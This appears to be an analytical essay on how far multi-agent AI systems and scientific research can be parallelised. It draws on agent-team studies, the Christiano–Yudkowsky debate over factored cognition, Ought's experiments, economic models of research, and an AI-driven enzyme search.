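A financial question is easy to split among agents. One can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's filings, and a third can work out how the merger affects the business. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each action sets up the next. To craft a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the item. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe takes a single lookup and every agent can see the inventory.

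Kim and colleagues conclude that dependence between steps decides whether a team helps. The contrast is striking, but it is weaker evidence for that explanation than it appears. They reached the explanation by reading records of the runs after seeing the results. The two kinds of task also differ in how well a single agent does, and Kim and colleagues find that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model of all 260 runs includes the number of tools and the single agent's success rate, but not the length of the chain of dependent steps.

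The Minecraft example is also shallow, with only three steps. A team lost there because it spent its budget on messages, so the result is evidence about splitting short serial tasks among agents, and only weak evidence about long ones. The experiment didn't measure time, so it also can't show whether the financial teams finished sooner.

### The cost of splitting

Even when the parts of a task are independent, splitting it costs something. In a study of parallel agents from October 2026, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, describe two costs that a single agent avoids. Workers have to rediscover what the coordinator already knows, and someone has to fix inconsistencies between their results, such as two names for the same thing. They propose splitting a group of independent subtasks only if

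longest subtask + rediscovery + fixing < sum of all subtasks.

Three subtasks of 6,000, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens take 8,000 tokens in sequence and at least 6,000 in parallel, so a team is slower than working in sequence if its overhead exceeds 2,000 tokens. Four subtasks of 2,000 tokens also take 8,000 in sequence but can take as few as 2,000 in parallel, so the overhead would have to exceed 6,000 tokens to make the team slower. The rule uses tokens because models estimate the length of their own output fairly well but tend to judge time by how long a person would need.

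Lin and colleagues reduced both kinds of overhead by giving each worker a copy of the coordinator's whole conversation and writing down shared conventions before the workers start. On nine tasks, their system was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from parallel work.

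*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) uses a simpler model, in which coordination makes each agent less efficient. It adjusts Amdahl's formula so that N agents with an efficiency of E count as N × E agents. If 90% of a job can run in parallel, five agents at 50% efficiency give a speedup of 2.2 instead of 3.6. Enough extra agents always make up for the inefficiency in that formula, but not in the rule that Lin and colleagues use, because it adds the work of fixing inconsistencies to the longest subtask, and that work may well grow with the number of workers.

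Running several complete attempts side by side also saves time, but it makes the measurements harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues tested a system that does this and also splits each attempt into parallel parts. They used GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and running code. On the hardest questions, the average time fell from 772 to 268 seconds, a factor of 2.9. However, the system ran three attempts and chose an answer as soon as two had finished, so some of the saving came from not waiting for the slowest. Accuracy was only about 10% with or without the system, so most of the measured times are for wrong answers.

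Evidence from programming is clearer because tests can confirm the result. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) divides a project among agents according to which parts depend on which, and reports speedups of up to 2.10×. The gains were largest on projects with the most dependencies, contrary to what the Minecraft results suggest. This is probably because a careful division gives closely linked parts to the same agent, which saves the most communication when there are many links.

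Another test, in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), calculated repair times for programs made of separate modules with five bugs each. With four modules, one agent needed 2.4 minutes and a team needed 3.5. With eight, one agent needed 4.2 minutes and the team 2.9. With 32, one agent needed 15.3 minutes and the team 4.1, a speedup of 3.7 times. The team used about twice as much input text at every size.

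These times assume that checking a repair takes no time. If each check takes one minute, the speedup for 32 modules drops from 3.7 to 2.4. If each check takes five minutes, the team is slower than one agent on eight modules. If each side waited for only one five-minute check, the team would still finish first, in 7.9 minutes compared with 9.2, so the team must spend longer waiting for checks than the single agent does. More agents can repair more modules at once, but they can't speed up a test, and any repair that depends on the test's result has to wait for it.

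## How deep research is

Researchers wait for tests too, and an experiment can take weeks where a software check takes minutes. But much of the work in a research project doesn't have to wait for anything. The steps sort roughly like this:

| Step | Example | What the next step waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Read 500 papers and combine the notes | The slowest reader |
| Screening candidates | Test 10,000 compounds for one effect | The slowest test |
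| Replicating a result | Twenty laboratories repeat an experiment | The slowest laboratory |
| Sweeping parameters | Try ten values for each of three settings, or 1,000 runs | The slowest run |
| Choosing the next experiment | Pick a dose after seeing what the last dose did | The last result |
| Forming a concept | Work out what a gene is, then ask what one gene does | The concept, since nobody can word the question without it |
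| Running one experiment | Grow cells for two weeks | The two weeks |

In the first four rows, the total size can reach thousands of calls, but the serial depth stays at two because there is one round of work and then one call to combine the results. The work in the other three rows is what makes a project deep.

Even so, people can often shorten the chain of experiments by running more of them. Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose, which could lie in any of 1,000 narrow ranges, and one experiment shows whether a given dose is above or below that point. A researcher who runs one experiment at a time can halve the possibilities with each. With k experiments in each round, every round divides the possibilities by k + 1:

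| Experiments per round | Rounds | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

If each experiment takes a week, the plan with the fewest experiments takes ten weeks. The fastest plan takes one week but needs a hundred times as many experiments, and it is possible because the researcher can list all the possible results in advance. With ten settings instead of one, and ten values for each, a full sweep would take ten billion runs, so people have to try some combinations and use the results to choose the next ones. Research that needs a missing concept is even harder to do in parallel, because nobody can list concepts that don't exist yet.

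### Can inquiry be cut into one-day pieces?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used an example of this kind against Christiano's plan. He asked how agents who each live for only one day could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, if they start out knowing arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. Hessian-free optimisation trains a neural network using the curvature of its error as well as the slope. Writing out the curvature takes one number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights, but the method uses the curvature without writing out these numbers. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it to somebody without calculus.

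One answer is that short-lived agents can always do the research by simply following instructions. In its review, Ought notes that people who split up questions and pass along pointers can run any computer program, since each person can carry out a single step and needs to see only one place in memory. Yudkowsky accepts this but doesn't think it helps. People who carry out steps they don't understand can't tell whether the whole is doing something harmful, so their good intentions don't carry over to it. Running a program this way is also the worst case for serial depth. If each step depends on the one before, S equals the number of steps, and a billion steps at one second each take nearly 32 years.

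In his replies inside *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* and in the discussion below it, Christiano argues that the work can be split without this blind obedience. His arguments have quite different consequences for serial depth and total size.

He claims first that many people can hold a body of knowledge between them. Each person might be responsible for one condition that a theory has to meet. He thinks this works for anything that people can write down formally, including calculus. He also thinks a trained mathematician's intuition mostly reaches the same conclusions as the formal rules, but faster. If so, replacing intuition with formal rules increases both total size and serial depth. An expert might see in one step a conclusion that takes 50 lines to derive, and if each line depends on the one before, that part of the chain becomes 50 times as long.

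For strokes of insight, Christiano suggests a search in which many copies each propose an idea and other copies judge the proposals. This greatly increases total size but hardly changes serial depth. If one attempt in a million hits on the right idea, three million attempts give a 95% chance that at least one does, and all of them can happen on the same day. Christiano thinks the real question is whether the judges can recognise the right idea without falling for a persuasive wrong one.

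When branches of an inquiry depend on each other's results, he would rerun one branch inside the other, which adds calls but doesn't lengthen the chain.

The commenter who pressed Christiano on this imagined a scientist who needs a week to digest all the work so far and then leaves, so that a successor has to spend another week digesting it. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of new thinking and each person works for eight hours, including the time spent reading notes. If reading takes one hour, 143 people working in sequence can finish the project. If it takes seven hours, 1,000 people are needed, and if it takes eight, the project never ends. Christiano's answer is that no single person should need to read everything, since each can ask others about the parts they need. He called it an open question whether that works.

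He also accepted that short-lived agents can't split up some kinds of knowledge. When someone learns a skill by long practice, the knowledge may exist only in their brain and come out only when they face the kind of problem they practised on. Short-lived agents have to learn such a skill again from scratch, and if it came from contact with the world, they need the same contact. For research, this means that the chain of experiments remains, even if all the thinking between them divides perfectly.

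Christiano called his dispute with Yudkowsky "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which they expected different results. I find his case strongest where people can recognise a good answer when they see one, and weakest where that takes years of background. Neither argument includes a number for how deep an actual piece of research is.

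### What happened when people tried

Ought ran experiments with people on this question. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines its subject as solving hard problems through small contributions from people who don't know the big picture.

In relay programming, the first of these experiments, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in short turns, each continuing from the last person's notes. One puzzle of the kind they used asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. The answer is 127,035,954,683, the cube of 5,027. Once somebody has the idea of sorting each cube's digits and looking for matches, helpers can sort the digits of the first 9,999 cubes in parallel and one caller can group the results, so W is 10,000 and S is 2. The relay still puts the players in a single chain. It tests whether people with a few minutes each can arrive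 at the idea.

Some pieces did split off cleanly. In the discussion of *solving math problems by relay*, one person recalls a puzzle about primes that clearly needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. That was a ten-minute job that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. The relay also had a lasting effect on one player, who now documents projects so that they are faster to pick up again. The time it takes to pick up a project is the reading time in the calculation above. The relay settled little about the larger question, since a small group may get stuck only because it is small, and the theory is about trees with far more people than any experiment can recruit.

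A later experiment by Ought (2020) gives better numbers. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and said how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

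| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge, on average | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The judges did better with evidence than without it, but the two deeper versions differ by one correct verdict. Ought also chose the pass marks separately for each column, after seeing the data. Three other settings for the deepest trees gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%.

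Several of the mistakes came from information that was hard to split into short pieces. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could show it. In another case, the judges overlooked that none of the subclaims supported the point that mattered. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but didn't test them.

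The experiment provides little evidence about serial depth. Each judge assumed that the subclaims below their step were true, so all the steps of a tree could be judged in parallel, with about 32 judgements for each of the deepest trees. The expert who wrote the tree had read the whole review and had already done the part that might need a long chain of steps.

### Adding more researchers

Economists have studied what happens to discovery when a field gets more people. In the model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, the number of new ideas per year is

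new ideas = δ × L^λ × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ says how well researchers work side by side. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Below 1 they get in each other's way, which Jones compared to stepping on toes. The exponent φ says whether old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find.

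Samuel Kortum estimated in 1993, from American patents and research spending, that the number of patents grows as research effort raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.6. Ten times the effort would then give 1.3 to 4 times as many patents.

Jones's exponent of 0.6 doesn't correspond to a fixed serial share in Amdahl's formula. A fourfold gain from ten times the people implies that about 17% of the work is sequential, but a gain of nearly 16 from a hundred times the people implies only 5%. The formulas disagree because Amdahl's has a maximum gain and Jones's doesn't. Jones's formula also describes a whole economy rather than a single task. An economy has thousands of unrelated projects, so extra researchers could each start something new without waiting for anyone. If returns still diminish, the likely reasons include duplicated work and a shortage of good people or good projects, as well as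 waiting.

The best-known figure in this literature has the same problem. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each doubling may have come to need more work, or the additional researchers may have contributed less each. The figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither one gives the length of the chain.

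### A wide search for an enzyme

Reports from AI companies show which steps their agents can already run in parallel. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company's models designed proteins to stick to chosen targets. One version gave a single session 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to work on all the targets at once. Using the full allowance would take about 260 chips running the whole time. Another version gave each target its own session and ran all the sessions in parallel. People then ordered the proteins and interpreted the laboratory measurements. The laboratory can test all the designs together, so a single round is wide. A second round that uses the first round's results has to wait for the laboratory, however much computing is available.

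The largest example comes from Anthropic's new biology group, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. The group asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

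In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports a search by AI agents that ran for 21.5 hours without human input. Across 949 sessions, the agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

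The 949 sessions took at most about 20,000 agent-hours, the total if every session had run for the full 21.5 hours. The search used 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 per session. Assuming 50 tokens per second, writing that many takes 76 minutes, so all the sessions together would take about 1,200 hours, plus any time spent waiting for database searches. At that speed, an average of about 56 sessions were working at once. No chain of steps can take longer than the run, so the parallelism was at least that high.

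The discovery came from an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, not from the mass scoring. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. This chain is short, and the width helped mainly by giving the agents many chances to come across something odd.

The work that followed was slower. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats are read out as a set of short RNAs. When Anthropic announced the result, the scientists hadn't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and nobody knew what the system was for.

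How much of the discovery was made in those 21.5 hours is also disputed. Earlier studies of a large virus had already identified the underlying enzyme, and Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to see that the repeats and a neighbouring protein belong with it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, says the finding matches work his team had already shown to Claude (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Irish Times, 2026). He doesn't allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

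If Mestre is right about the guidance, people worked through part of the chain behind the discovery before the run began, so 21.5 hours understates its length. If the two groups worked independently, they answered the same question twice, which adds to the total size of research but not to the number of distinct questions. This kind of duplication pushes Jones's λ below 1.

### How to measure it

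Nobody has measured the serial depth of a research programme. Proof libraries record which result uses which, and tests of agents record how many steps they take in a row, but researchers don't normally write down which question needed which answer. A log of exactly that would be enough. For the enzyme search and what should follow it, the log might look like this, with the links reconstructed from Constantin's account:

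| | Question | Needs | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which reverse transcriptases are in the database? | None | Yes |
| 2 | Which of 3,564 protein families look like partners? | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | What lies beside this unusual enzyme? | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | How many repeats are there, and how evenly are they spaced? | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Does any known system look like this? | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | Do the repeats produce RNA? | 4, 5 | Yes |
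| 7 | Is the enzyme active? | 3 | No |
| 8 | Does the enzyme work on those RNAs? | 6, 7 | No |
| 9 | What is the system for? | 8 | No |

The longest chain has six questions (1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9), and two of them are still open. If each of the 3,564 families counts as a question, the total is 3,572 and the parallelism is about 595. Nearly all of these questions are part of question 2, which isn't on the longest chain, so using a thousand times as many agents to score families wouldn't answer question 9 any sooner.

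In such a log, the person asking each question would have to note at the time which earlier answers it used, because a researcher who asked question 6 after question 5 may only have happened to work in that order. Somebody could then check a sample of these links by giving an AI agent everything the researchers knew at that point except one earlier answer, and running it 20 times to see how often it asks the same question anyway. If it never does, the link is probably real. If it does in most runs, the question could have been asked earlier. Checking 100 links this way would take 2,000 runs. The test works only on research newer than the model, because the agent must not have learned the outcome in training.

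Start and finish times belong in the log as well, because the number of questions in a chain is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Researchers in Osaka first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, experiments showed in 2007 that bacteria use them against viruses, and scientists turned the system into an editing tool in 2012. The 20 years between the first two steps include experiments that nobody could have hurried, but also many years when hardly anyone was working on the repeats. A log would show how many of those years passed before someone asked the next question, and how many it then took to answer it.
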